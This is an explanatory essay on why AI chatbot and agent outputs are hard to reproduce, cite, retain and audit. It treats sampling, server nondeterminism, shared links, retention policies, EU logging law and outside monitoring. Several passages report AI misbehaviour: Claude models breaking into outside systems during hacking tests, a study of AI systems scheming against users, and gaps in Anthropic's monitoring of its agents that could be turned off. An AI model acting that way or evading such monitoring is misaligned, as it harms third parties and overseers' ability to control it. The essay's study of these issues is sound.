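The obvious way to check a reported AI answer is to ask the same question again. In May 2024, screenshots of absurd and dangerous answers from Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, were spreading online. Google's Liz Reid encouraged anyone who saw such a screenshot to run the search themselves. According to Quartz, she wrote that some were real but many were fakes, and that the alleged answers on leaving dogs in cars and smoking while pregnant "never appeared".

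Reid may well have been right about the fakes, because Google could check its own records. When anyone else ran the search again, it generated a new summary, whereas another copy of a newspaper would have contained the original story. So a harmless summary today does not show what the same search produced last week.

Some of the variation is deliberate. A model writes one token at a time, and it gives every possible next token a score. In Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, a tutorial on why AI agents behave differently from run to run, a token with score *z* gets a probability proportional to e^(*z*/*T*). *T* is a setting called the temperature. The program then draws a token at random according to these probabilities. For four tokens with scores of 2.5, 1.35, 1 and −1, they are:

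| Temperature | Token A | Token B | Token C | Token D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 87% | 9% | 4% | 0.1% |
| 1 | 64% | 20% | 14% | 2% |
| 2 | 45% | 25% | 21% | 8% |

At a temperature of 1, two independent runs produce the same token 47% of the time (0.64² + 0.20² + 0.14² + 0.02²). In a reply with ten such choices, the two runs would match on all of them about once in 2,000 tries. Many tokens in ordinary prose are far more predictable, but a long reply has hundreds of tokens, and one different token changes the model's input for the next one.

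A program can repeat its random draws if it starts from the same *seed*, the number that determines them. Some providers let customers set a seed, but Hydari and Iqbal point out that these providers describe repeatability as best-effort because the systems behind the service can change.

The text that reaches the model can also change while the user's question stays the same. Most chatbots have a *system prompt*, a set of instructions that comes before the user's message and is usually hidden from the user. In 2025 xAI blamed an "unauthorised modification" for unsolicited posts by its chatbot Grok about "white genocide" in South Africa, Dawn reported. When an AI expert asked Grok who might have changed its system prompt, it named a "most likely" culprit. That was presumably a guess, since a chatbot has no obvious way to check who edited its instructions.

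Many chatbots also store notes about a user from earlier conversations and add them to later ones. Two people who type the same question may therefore send the model different texts without knowing it.

The answers of chatbots that search the web depend on what is online at that moment. In February 2026 Full Fact, a British fact-checking organisation, began asking ChatGPT, Grok and several versions of Google's Gemini neutral questions about false claims just before it published its articles, and again afterwards. In the first five months it recorded 39 major errors. For example, ChatGPT, Grok and Gemini 2.5 Pro all mistook a fake picture of a Ryanair cabin window for a real one, but answered correctly after Full Fact's article appeared.

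Anyone who repeated the question a week later would have received a correct answer and might have concluded that a genuine screenshot of the wrong one was a forgery. New answers can also contain new errors. Grok stopped giving a false quotation from Zohran Mamdani, the mayor of New York, but then wrongly stated that he was not the mayor.

Full Fact could not tell which versions people were using in apps, so it tested models through the interface for software developers. OpenAI replied that this was not the typical ChatGPT experience. Google said the Gemini models were out of date and that its own retest on the Gemini website "consistently debunked" the claims. These are fair objections to treating the 39 errors as what ordinary users saw. But Google ran its retest after Full Fact contacted it, when the website could draw on published fact checks, so the retest is poor evidence of what the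 website would have shown earlier.

### The same question a thousand times

In September 2025, Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* showed that the same model can produce different outputs from the same input even when the temperature is set to zero. At that setting, the program always takes the token with the highest score, so the outputs should be identical.

The company sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to Qwen3-235B-A22B-Instruct-2507, an open model from Alibaba, and had it write 1,000 tokens each time. It got 80 different texts, and the most common one came up 78 times. All 1,000 responses were the same for the first 102 tokens, which included Feynman's date of birth. At the 103rd token, 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City".

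The cause begins with rounding. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. With three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 still gives 1,000. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010.

A server handles several users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects how it splits up its sums. The result can therefore depend on how busy the server is. Given exactly the same batch, the server produces exactly the same output. Thinking Machines Lab found that the random order in which parallel parts of a chip finish, a common explanation for the variation, plays no role here. The differences in the sums are tiny and matter only when two tokens are nearly tied, but once one token differs, the rest of the text can differ too.

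To fix this, Thinking Machines Lab rewrote the operations that add up long lists of numbers so that the order of addition no longer depended on the batch. All 1,000 texts were then identical. In a speed test with a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 42 seconds instead of 26.

The original experiment also illustrates how little failing to reproduce an output proves. Suppose a user has a genuine reply containing "New York City", and each new run has a 0.8% chance of producing those words at that point. If the provider tries 20 times, there is an 85% chance that it never sees them (0.992^20). It would need 373 runs for a 95% chance of seeing them at least once. Even a match would show only that the model can write those words, not that it wrote them on the day the user claims.

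Engineers have since reduced the slowdown from making outputs repeatable. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reported a slowdown of about 34% in SGLang, a program for running models on servers. *LLM-42* (2026) pointed out that one request for a repeatable answer can also slow down other users by forcing its whole batch through the slower method, which in one test cut the server's output by 56%. In November 2026, Xin, Feng and colleagues' *Detent* reduced the time per token to between 1.04 and 1.17 times the normal figure, compared with 1.67 to 10.3 times for existing methods. Speed is therefore becoming a weak reason not to make outputs repeatable, but a chatbot's users depend on the server's operator to turn the method on.

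*Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* found that the number and version of the chips cause numerical differences, as batches do. This especially affects reasoning models, because a small difference can grow over their long chains of intermediate steps.

*Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) eliminated the effect of batches by sending requests one at a time, with a fixed seed. It tested another common shortcut, in which a server stores its calculations for the beginning of a prompt and reuses them when a later prompt begins the same way. With reuse turned off, repeated runs of 80 multi-step tasks matched in every token. With a small Qwen model, reuse changed the output in 37% of tasks, and in 83% when the model was compressed to four bits per number. The request doesn't include what the server had stored, so nobody could reconstruct that later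 from the prompt, the seed and the model's name.

On a set of school mathematics problems, these differences turned some right answers wrong and some wrong answers right, with no detectable effect on average accuracy. They matter little when measuring how good a model is, but much more when establishing what it told a particular person.

### One sentence, with and without its prompt

Even an exact copy of an output can mislead without its prompt, as with the insult to a politician that a user had asked the model to translate. "You can stop taking the tablets today" looks like reckless medical advice, but it may be a correct translation of a doctor's note that the user pasted in Polish.

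The reply "Yes, that should be fine. Have a good evening!" is dangerous if the prompt was "I've had six beers and I feel OK. Can I drive home?" No reader who saw only the reply would worry about it, and no list of dangerous words would catch it.

The prompt may not be enough either. If the user wrote earlier, "Play the irresponsible friend in my short story," the answer about driving is dialogue. If the chatbot belongs to a bar that used the system prompt to instruct it to agree with customers, the bar shares the blame with the provider.

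### Links to shared conversations

ChatGPT users can put a conversation on a web page and share the link. An earlier OpenAI help page, *ChatGPT Shared Links FAQ*, presented this as a replacement for "the old and burdensome method of sharing screenshots". A link is also better evidence than a screenshot, because the text comes from OpenAI's website and a forger can't simply type it in.

The page may still leave out context a reader needs. According to OpenAI's *Sharing conversations and scheduled tasks in ChatGPT*, a user can share a single reply without the rest of the conversation. A link to "You can stop taking the tablets today" would then show a genuine reply but mislead readers who couldn't see what came before it.

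The page is also not permanent. The user can update a shared conversation, and deleting the link, the conversation or the account takes the page down. Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT's sharing feature has privacy risks* warns that visitors then get a "404 Not Found" error. Anyone who has already imported the conversation keeps a copy, much as a library kept its copy of a newspaper, but that copy is in another ChatGPT account, so OpenAI holds it too. Links from company and university workspaces open only for members of the same workspace, which excludes most auditors.

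In the summer of 2025, some shared ChatGPT conversations came closer to real publication. Users could choose to make a shared chat discoverable, and search engines indexed those chats. Fast Company found nearly 4,500 of them in Google's results, The Washington Times (2025) reported. *OpenAI will no longer let ChatGPT conversations be discoverable on Google* (Morris, 2025) describes a growing number of complaints about privacy before OpenAI removed the option on 31 July.

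For a while, strangers could find, read and save these outputs. But a newspaper's editors had decided to publish what it printed, while many of these users had misunderstood the sharing option. *The ChatGPT sharing dialog* (Willison, 2025) quotes OpenAI's security chief calling the option a "short-lived experiment" with too many opportunities to share things by accident. The shared chats were also a tiny and unrepresentative sample of what people asked ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's current help page, the company does not intend shared pages for search engines.

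### Screenshots

Faking a screenshot of a chatbot takes no special skill. Anyone can use a web browser to edit the text on a page before capturing it. A user can also tell the model exactly what to reply and then crop out the instruction, which makes a genuine output misleading.

In November 2025 an account on X posted a picture of a thank-you letter by the singer Addison Rae with a ChatGPT prompt apparently left in it. *Addison Rae Did NOT Leave ChatGPT Prompt In Grammys Thank You Note* (Schenk, 2025) traced the picture to that account, which was openly satirical. An anonymous forger who didn't reveal the joke would have been harder to expose.

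Chatbots can now make such pictures themselves. When the German newsroom CORRECTIV tested whether AI assistants would write fake news, ChatGPT produced an invented article as a realistic browser screenshot, according to Jordan News' *Investigation Flags ChatGPT on Fake News*. Readers can compare a fake article with the newspaper's website, but they have no public record to compare with a screenshot of a private chat. A company or user can therefore also dismiss a genuine screenshot as fake.

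Video is not much more reliable as evidence. PolitiFact looked into clips in which Amazon's voice assistant Alexa appeared to make strange claims that other people could not reproduce. One explanation Amazon had given for such clips was that customers can record replies and schedule them to play on their own devices.

Some browser extensions can also save a copy of a chat. The Geneva Graduate Institute mentions A.I. Archives, which creates a public link to the chat. The copy is outside the provider's control, but if the extension copies whatever the browser displays, it would also copy any text the user had altered there.

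### What citation guides ask for

Authors who quote a chatbot have to tell readers where the words came from. *Personal communication*, from the Norwegian writing guide Søk & Skriv, explains that Chicago style treats a chat like a letter or private message because nobody else can find or reproduce it. Okanagan College's *Researching with Artificial Intelligence* says a Chicago note should give the author, version number, developer, date and web address, with the prompt optional.

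Trinity University (2025) tells students to cite the particular chat if it has a public link and otherwise to cite only the tool. Students can add the full transcript as an appendix. Cal State LA's citation format includes the prompt, the model version, the company, the date and a stable link.

The Bluebook, the main manual of legal citation in the United States, is stricter. Its 22nd edition, from May 2025, requires authors to save a screenshot of the output as a PDF, and a web address alone is no longer enough, as the Tarlton Law Library notes. The citation must quote the prompt exactly and give the name of the person who wrote it, the model and its version, the date, and where the PDF is on file.

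Gunder (2026) argues in *Yikes! The Bluebook's Generative AI Rule Is Flawed* that real prompts don't fit in a citation. A lawyer may upload several documents, ask for a draft and correct it many times. The last prompt might be "Please rewrite that to capitalize the word Court", which doesn't explain the result. Quoting the prompts in full could reveal a client's confidential information. One of the Bluebook's own examples doesn't quote the prompt.

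Gunder argues convincingly against putting the prompt in a footnote. The argument is weaker against keeping the whole transcript on file, at least when an author quotes the output as evidence of what a chatbot wrote, and Gunder accepts that authors should preserve outputs in such cases. If a law review stores the transcript, someone other than the provider has a copy, although that copy still comes from the author whose quotation is in question. None of these citation formats has a place for the system prompt, the chatbot's memory or the web pages it fetched.

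### A slip for a chat

An output has no printed issue to supply what a slip left out, so its *provenance record*, the data needed to say where it came from, has to include the surrounding material as well:

| Field | Question that nobody can answer without it |
|---|---|
| Full text of the output, as generated and as displayed | Is the quotation complete, and did a filter change what the user saw? |
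| Prompt, with any uploaded files | Did the user ask for advice, a translation or a joke? |
| Conversation number and all earlier messages | Was the output part of a story or role-play? |
| Provider and exact model version | Which model wrote it, and is that model still in use? |
| System prompt and the user's own standing instructions | Did the model's operator or the user cause the fault? |
| Stored memories that the model received | Why did this user get a different answer from others? |
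| Search results and documents, as fetched | Did the model invent the error or copy it? |
| Temperature, seed and other settings | Was the answer typical, or an unlikely draw? |
| Date and time, with time zone | Did the answer come before or after a correction or update? |
| Who made the record, and when | Whose word is the reader taking for all this? |

A person who had Grok's wrong answer about the Ryanair picture could have used the time and the search results to show that it came before Full Fact's article. The later, correct answer would then have been no reason to suspect that the wrong one was forged.

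The version field should identify the exact model, not just the product, much as a newspaper's date was sometimes useless without the edition. The settings matter less in most disputes, because an auditor can establish what the user asked and what the model answered without them. But the auditor can't estimate how often other users would get the same answer unless the settings are recorded.

A record can be complete and still be false. A clipping bureau's slip pointed to newspaper copies that the bureau didn't control, but an AI provider writes the provenance record itself and could alter it unless an outside check, such as a cryptographic proof, prevents this.

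### A slip for an agent's run

An agent needs such a record for every step. Hydari and Iqbal describe its work as a loop. The model receives the user's goal, the conversation so far, stored memories and a list of tools, and writes an output. Software turns that output into an action, such as a database search, and adds the result to the input for the next step. A small difference in wording can change the action. For example, a search for customers whose status is "active" returns different people from a search for "active" or "pending". Hydari and Iqbal therefore recommend logging the whole run, because the final answer often doesn't show which step diverged.

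Suppose a shop's agent wrongly tells a customer that an order doesn't qualify for a refund. The chat shows only the refusal. To find the cause, an auditor would need these fields in addition to those for a chat:

| Field for each step | Question that nobody can answer without it |
|---|---|
| Everything the model received as input | Did it have the current refund policy? |
| Tools and permissions available | Could it have issued a refund or passed the case to a person? |
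| Model's output and the action the software took from it | Did the model choose wrongly, or did the software misread it? |
| Tool call, with its exact details | Did the agent look up the right order? |
| Tool's result, word for word | Did the database return the wrong delivery date? |
| Failed checks, retries and blocked actions | Did a rule or a time-out stop a refund that the model had approved? |
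| Changes to files, databases and memory | What did the agent alter, and does anyone need to reverse it? |
| Time and order of the step | Did the agent refuse the refund before the lookup had finished? |

The tool's result is especially easy to lose. If the shop corrects the delivery date the next morning, an auditor who repeats the agent's search will find the right date and may blame the model for an error that came from the database.

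## Who keeps AI outputs, and what can outsiders collect for themselves?

Auditors usually depend on the provider to keep records of chats and agent runs, and its retention policy determines how long it keeps them. Libraries kept their newspapers even if a politician wanted an issue gone, but a chatbot user can often delete the provider's copy of a conversation.

### How long providers keep conversations

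Retention depends on how a person reaches the model. Someone who opens the ChatGPT or Claude app at home has a consumer account, while an employer may supply a business account with its own rules. Other companies' software uses a programming interface, or API, so a person who asks an airline's chatbot about a refund may be using an OpenAI or Anthropic model without knowing it.

OpenAI gives its retention periods in *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT* and in its developer guide. Anthropic gives its periods in *How long do you store my data?* for consumers and *How long do you store my organization's data?* for businesses.

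| Type of use | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Saved consumer chats | Until the user deletes them, then up to 30 days | Until the user deletes them, then up to 30 days |
| Business accounts | Until deletion or the end of a period the employer sets, then up to 30 days | Until the customer deletes them, then up to 30 days |
| API | Up to 30 days in monitoring logs | Up to 30 days |
| API with zero retention | Nothing, with a few exceptions | Nothing, by agreement |
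| Chats that break the rules | Longer if security requires it | Up to 2 years |

OpenAI's support staff can't restore a deleted chat, even if the user needs it as evidence. The 30-day limit for erasing deleted chats doesn't apply to a chat that OpenAI has already stripped of identifying details and separated from the account, but the user could hardly find it again. ChatGPT's temporary chats don't appear in the user's history unless the user saves them, though OpenAI may keep a copy for up to 30 days for safety purposes.

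Anthropic may keep chats for up to five years in de-identified form if the user lets it train models on them. Those records could help a researcher study general habits, but they would be of little use to someone trying to prove what Claude wrote to them on a particular day.

Employers have more control. OpenAI lets qualifying organisations choose how long it keeps their data, according to *Business data privacy, security, and compliance*. ChatGPT's app listing on Slack, a workplace messaging service, gives 90 days as the shortest retention period for a workspace.

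Legal requirements can extend any of these periods. OpenAI states this exception on its page about The New York Times's demands for data in a lawsuit. The court in that case ordered OpenAI to keep chats it would otherwise have deleted.

### Accounts for which nothing is kept

OpenAI's monitoring logs for the API can contain prompts, outputs and the results of automatic safety checks. Customers with approval for zero data retention can keep their text out of these logs. Even then, OpenAI keeps an image for human review if a scanner detects possible child sexual abuse, and some features still store data. For example, conversations that a program saves with OpenAI's stored conversations feature stay on OpenAI's servers until someone deletes them.

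Suppose a bank runs a chatbot on OpenAI's models with zero data retention, and the chatbot gives a customer wrong advice about a mortgage. If the customer complains, OpenAI has no transcript to search. The bank may have its own log, but the customer would have to rely on the bank they are complaining about to produce it.

Anthropic tried to limit zero retention in 2026. From 9 June, it kept all prompts and outputs of its strongest models for 30 days on every platform, according to *Data retention practices for Covered Models*. The company argues in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* that the most sophisticated misuse can spread over many tasks, sessions and accounts, so software that checks each exchange and then immediately discards it would find only harmless pieces.

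Anthropic's argument is sound for that kind of misuse, and the company had already used its Clio system to find one such network of accounts. The argument does not show that 30 days is the right period.

Many customers objected, especially in regulated industries. *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026) reports that Microsoft restricted its employees' use of the models. In September Anthropic offered eligible customers zero retention as a temporary measure. It also announced a system that lets customers store the monitoring data in their own cloud accounts, under their own encryption keys. OpenAI had announced a similar arrangement the month before.

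Anthropic's *Covered Models*, which includes the November release Claude Fable 5.2, still lists a 30-day minimum retention period as the default, so "drops" in Willing's headline slightly overstates the change. Zero retention is an exception for eligible businesses' internal applications, and Anthropic may withdraw it.

Under the new system, Anthropic's software looks for signs of serious misuse and alerts the customer, whose staff decide what to do. Anthropic's employees don't need to read anything, which helps a bank, for example, keep its clients' information private. But this makes outside audits harder. An auditor who wanted to know how often a model helped with fraud would have to ask each customer for its logs, and some customers' own employees might have committed the fraud.

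### Why the unflagged transcripts matter

When Anthropic's classifiers flag a conversation for breaking the company's rules, Anthropic may keep the text for two years and the classifier's score for seven. For the last five of those years, an auditor could see the score but not read the conversation.

The different retention periods also affect what an auditor can measure. Suppose that in January a provider's API produces 1,000 dangerous outputs and its classifiers flag 800 of them, a recall of 80%. By mid-March the provider has deleted everything it didn't flag. An auditor can still calculate the classifiers' precision from the flagged outputs, but not their recall, because the 200 dangerous outputs they missed are gone. To measure recall, the auditor would have had to sample the unflagged outputs within 30 days of their creation.

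Anthropic benefited from keeping unflagged transcripts of its own tests. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how Claude models broke into other organisations' computer systems during tests of the models' hacking ability. Anthropic had told the models they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet.

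An AI agent searched about 141,000 transcripts in which this could have happened. The search turned up three incidents, which Anthropic disclosed on 30 July. In August, staff collecting transcripts for the evaluation group METR noticed a set that the search had missed. It contained a fourth incident, from January. If Anthropic had deleted these transcripts after 30 days, the evidence would have been gone before anyone looked for it.

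Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A program first looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts, or 1.9%. Claude read those and found the same four incidents, but no others of similar or greater severity.

Finding all four incidents is a useful check on the search but a weak measure of its recall. A search that caught only 47% of such incidents would still have a 5% chance of catching all four (0.47⁴). The staff also knew about these four when they designed the search, so it is probably better at finding incidents like these than unfamiliar kinds.

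### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act will make some companies keep logs. The duty covers "high-risk" systems, such as those that rank job applicants, assess creditworthiness or mark exams. Three provisions divide the work:

- Article 12 requires that such a system can record events automatically throughout its life. The events must help people to spot risks and monitor how the system works.
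- Article 19 makes the company that supplies the system keep these logs for at least six months, if it controls them.
- Article 26(6) gives the organisation that uses the system the same duty for the logs under its control.

If a firm uses another company's software to rank applicants, both companies may have to keep records. An authority can also demand the supplier's logs if it gives reasons.

These duties were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but an amendment called the Digital Omnibus postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed above and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

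Even then, the Act will leave out most of the outputs discussed here. Wide use alone does not make a general chatbot a high-risk system. Article 19 may require a six-month log when an employer uses a model to rank job applicants, but it does not require one when a student asks the same model about a headache in ChatGPT.

The Act also requires a record of "events", which need not include the text. A log entry might show that a program gave application 4417 a score of 61 at 14:02, without including the CV or the model's explanation. Article 12 lists particular details only for remote biometric identification, such as finding a face in a crowd. These include the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match and the people who checked the result.

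ISO/IEC 24970, a technical standard on logging in AI systems, could make such logs more uniform. In 2025 it reached the stage at which national standards bodies vote on a draft. The draft describes what a logging system should be able to do and how to organise the information about each event. A common format would help a regulator compare logs from different suppliers. But such standards are voluntary, so this one would not require suppliers to keep more than the law demands.

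By contrast, the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lets a company keep personal data only for as long as its purpose requires, and people can often demand that the company erase their data. There are exceptions for legal duties, legal claims and some research. A possible future audit is a much weaker reason than these to keep a stranger's conversations about an illness. Article 19 of the AI Act allows a different retention period where data protection law requires one.

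Deleting conversations prevents them from being stolen later. A provider could limit the risk of theft while still allowing audits by keeping only a small random sample for longer, with names removed and access restricted. An auditor could use the sample to estimate how often a fault occurred, but it would rarely contain the specific conversation behind a complaint.

### Judging a company's monitoring from outside

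A provider that keeps its logs also has to search them well, and outsiders have few ways to tell how well it searches. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had an unusually close look at Anthropic in 2026.

An appendix to Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) describes how the company monitors its own staff's use of its models. About half of the text that its internal agents handled passed through a monitor that checked both prompts and outputs. A second stage removed false alarms and left about 50 transcripts a week for specialists to read. Anthropic acknowledged that the monitoring didn't cover all its agents and that there were simple ways to turn it off. It gave details of those weaknesses only in an unpublished version, partly to keep them out of future models' training data.

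Three METR researchers read the internal version of the report for *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). Their best guess was that Anthropic was right that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by acting against their developers' intentions, but mainly because the models weren't yet capable enough. They gave less credit to the safeguards, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They also doubted that Anthropic's methods would have revealed a higher risk if there had been one.

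Jurkovic and colleagues thought less of the monitoring because of examples that the public could not read. Someone who read only the public version would therefore have thought too well of the monitoring, even if every published sentence was accurate. Anthropic had a good reason to withhold the examples, since a list of gaps would help people avoid detection. But outsiders can't adjust for withheld evidence without knowing whether it is favourable.

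The review was "relatively lightweight" and relied entirely on Anthropic's report, so the researchers assessed a description of the monitoring, not the logs. The report could hardly have revealed weaknesses that Anthropic didn't know about. Earlier in the year, another METR employee had found several new weaknesses by spending three weeks attacking the monitoring system.

Anthropic could have vetoed the review or cut parts of it, but did neither. On 15 October it announced that it would give six METR staff closer access, including company computers, office space and nearly the same internal tools as its own risk team. It also gave up any right to veto publication of their risk analysis, according to the Japanese journalist Akinai Kanehiro (春夏冬, 2026).

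METR got more access for its next assessment, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), and had to keep more secret. The assessment examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could state its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, so readers can tell where the gaps are, but they have to trust METR when judging the conclusions.

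### Conversations that users donate

Romeike could read newspapers without their publishers' permission because anyone could buy a copy. The public can't subscribe to other people's AI chats, so researchers without access to a provider's logs have to obtain outputs in other ways.

One way for outsiders to collect AI outputs is to offer people a free chatbot in exchange for their conversations. For *WildChat* (2024), Zhao, Ren and colleagues paid for access to OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and put them on a public web page. Users had to agree first to let the researchers collect and publish what they wrote. In about a year, roughly 200,000 users produced a million conversations in 68 languages. Other researchers can search this collection for things its makers didn't think to look for, as they could search a library's newspapers.

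*WildChat* records most of what a slip would need for each conversation, including the full text on both sides, the model version, the time and the user's country. The researchers ran the chat page themselves, so this record doesn't depend on OpenAI's log. But the page sent requests to the models through the API, without ChatGPT's own system prompt, memory or other features, so the dataset is a good record of what GPT-4 wrote on that page but a less certain guide to what ChatGPT's customers saw.

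Its users weren't typical either. Automatic filters rated more than 10% of their messages and nearly 7% of the models' replies as toxic. Zhao and colleagues pointed out that a free service that required no account might attract people who wanted to write things they wouldn't enter elsewhere. It also attracted people who knew its host site, which is popular with programmers.

A collection of a million conversations is enough to find common behaviour. A fault that occurs once in 100,000 conversations should appear in it about ten times. If a fault occurs once in ten million, the collection has about a 90% chance of containing no examples (e^(−0.1)), yet a service with a billion conversations a week would produce about a hundred every week.

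Consent solves only part of the privacy problem. *Trust No Bot* (Mireshghallah, Antoniak and colleagues, 2024) examined *WildChat* conversations and found identifying details in 48% of translation requests and 16% of requests to edit code. A user who pastes in someone else's letter for translation can agree to publish their own words, but the letter's writer hasn't agreed to its publication.

### Press reports about AI failures

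The AI Incident Database, which opened in 2020, is much like an old clipping archive. Volunteers and staff collect reports, mostly from the press, of cases in which an AI system allegedly caused harm or nearly did. Editors group the reports about each event under one number, so ten articles about the same accident count as one incident. By the end of 2025 the database had more than a thousand incidents.

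In 2022, Jake Moffatt asked Air Canada's chatbot about discounted fares for travel to a funeral. The chatbot wrongly wrote that Moffatt could claim the discount after the trip, and the airline refused to pay. Moffatt had kept a screenshot of the chatbot's answer. In February 2024, a tribunal in British Columbia ordered the airline to pay compensation, and newspapers around the world reported the decision.

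The output therefore took more than a year to reach the public record. It would not have got there if Moffatt had closed the window without saving anything, or had accepted losing a few hundred dollars. Other passengers may have received the same advice and done one or the other.

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, runs a similar monitor using software that searches a commercial news feed for articles about AI incidents, groups those that seem to describe the same event and sorts them by subject. The monitor also includes hazards, events that could have led to harm but did not. It goes back to 2014 and covers thousands of events, many more than volunteers could handle. It probably makes more mistakes about which articles belong together, and because it relies on English-language news, it leaves out much of the world.

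Neither collection can show whether AI is becoming more dangerous. Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025* cites 233 incidents for 2024 from the AI Incident Database, 56% more than for 2023. Between late 2023 and late 2024, ChatGPT's weekly users tripled from 100 million to 300 million, so incidents per ChatGPT user fell by nearly half. Neither change is good evidence about how dangerous AI is, because many of the incidents had nothing to do with ChatGPT and journalists' interest in AI also changed. A safety campaigner who counted clippings about boiler explosions would have had the same difficulty.

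These databases are more useful for finding out what can go wrong. A company planning a refund chatbot can read about Air Canada's mistake and avoid repeating it.

### Transcripts that users post

Some researchers collect AI outputs that users post themselves instead of relying on press reports. This gives them more of the original text, because a journalist may quote only one sentence of a long exchange.

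Xiao, Treude and colleagues (2024) built *DevGPT*, a collection of 29,778 prompts and replies, from links to ChatGPT conversations that programmers had put in their code and discussions. The discussion around a link often showed what the programmer did with the answer. Useless answers are probably rare in the collection, because a programmer had to find an answer worth sharing.

In November 2025, The Washington Post analysed a larger set of 47,000 English conversations from shared ChatGPT links, which the Internet Archive, a nonprofit library of web pages, had saved. ChatGPT began its replies with "yes", "correct" or something similar nearly ten times as often as with "no" or "wrong". Such a ratio can result from flattery, but also from users asking questions to which the answer is yes. The set included only conversations for which someone had created a link, perhaps to show a friend something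 impressive.

The Internet Archive also kept copies that neither OpenAI nor the users controlled, which the providers' policies don't provide for. It could do this only because the pages were public.

Researchers can also search posts for one kind of behaviour. In *Scheming in the wild* (2026), the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, looked for cases of AI systems secretly working against their users' or developers' wishes. It searched more than 180,000 transcripts that people shared online between October 2025 and March 2026, and identified 698 incidents. The monthly number rose nearly fivefold over the period, while general discussion of the subject grew much less.

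That comparison makes it less likely that the rise came only from public interest in scheming. The rise could still have come from people giving agents longer tasks and more permissions, and so having more chances to see such behaviour. The figure of 698 out of 180,000, or 0.4%, also does not measure how often AI systems scheme. People post a transcript because something surprising happened, and a user whom an agent successfully deceived would have nothing to post. The researchers also had to judge many cases from screenshots, without seeing the earlier instructions.

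### The same questions, asked on a schedule

Outsiders can ask an AI questions themselves instead of waiting for users to share answers. They can then decide what to ask and how often, and they know how many answers they received, including those with no faults.

The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, and the BBC collected AI answers on a large scale for *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025). Between late May and early June 2025, 22 broadcasters in 18 countries asked ChatGPT, Microsoft's Copilot, Google's Gemini and Perplexity the same 30 news questions, in 14 languages. Journalists checked more than 3,000 answers for accuracy, sources, context and the separation of fact from opinion.

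They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers. Sourcing was the most common problem, with serious faults in 31% of answers, such as a missing reference or one that didn't support the claim. Outdated information was also common. ChatGPT still named Pope Francis as the current pope weeks after he had died. Gemini had significant problems in 76% of its answers, more than twice the share of any other assistant.

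The 3,000 answers weren't independent, because they came from only 30 questions, and a hard question could cause all four assistants to make mistakes in every country. The margin of error for the 45% is therefore somewhere between about 2 percentage points, if the answers had been independent, and about 18, if every answer to a given question had come out the same. The difference between Gemini and the others is more certain, since they all faced the same questions.

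The broadcasters also asked the assistants to use the broadcasters' articles where possible, and lifted the technical blocks that normally keep some chatbots off their websites. This was a sensible way to test how well assistants handle good journalism. But ordinary users don't make that request, so the answers they get may rely on other sources and be better or worse.

Repeating a test makes it possible to track changes in the answers. In the BBC's first test, in December 2024, 51% of the answers had significant problems. In its part of the 2025 study, 37% did. The questions were different, so the improvement is plausible but not certain. Using the same questions each time would make the results easier to compare, but providers could then correct those answers, and questions about the news soon go out of date. One solution is to repeat half the questions and replace the rest.

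A fixed list can't reveal what users ask in private, or what a chatbot writes after three hours of conversation with someone it has stored notes about. It can also miss rare errors in the very questions on the list. Suppose a chatbot gives a dangerous dose of ibuprofen in one of every thousand answers to the same question. The four designs would then have quite different chances of recording it:

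| Design | What has to happen first | Can it show how common the error is? |
|---|---|---|
| Donated conversations | Someone asks on the researchers' page | Only among that page's users |
| Incident database | The answer causes alleged harm, and the press reports it | No |
| Posted transcripts | The user notices the error and posts it | No |
| Scheduled questions | The question is on the list, and the researchers ask it often enough | Yes, for that wording and that version of the product |

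An outsider would have to ask the question about 3,000 times for a 95% chance of seeing the error. In the EBU's design, where each broadcaster put each question to each assistant once, the chance would have been about 2%. The same error might appear in the incident database sooner, because millions of people ask chatbots about medicines and only one of them needs to reach a journalist.

### Monitoring firms now watch chatbots too

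The successors of the clipping bureaus have begun to sell companies services based on this last method. Meltwater, a media monitoring firm, offers GenAI Lens, which tracks how ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and other assistants describe a client and its competitors. Muck Rack, which sells software to public relations departments, offers a similar product called Generative Pulse that also reports which articles and websites the assistants cite.

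Clients give a monitoring firm names and subjects to track, as they did with Romeike's clipping bureau. The bureau searched newspapers, which were published whether or not a client ordered clippings and which other people had also read. A monitoring firm instead sends a chatbot a prompt such as "Which is the best bank for students?" and reports the reply. Customers may never have asked that question in those words, and the chatbot might have named a different bank if the prompt had been worded differently.

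The number of answers that mention a company also varies by chance. If a bank appears in 6 of 20 answers one week and 9 of 20 the next, the chatbot may not have changed. A difference of three or more in either direction would occur by chance in about 40% of such comparisons. A client should therefore ask for the full list of prompts, the number of repetitions and the answers that didn't mention the client.

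## What happened when newspapers asked a court for ChatGPT's logs?

Monitoring firms ask chatbots their own questions because they can't read what other people have asked. A court, however, can order a provider to disclose its log. A group of American news publishers has been trying since 2024 to get evidence from ChatGPT's log this way.

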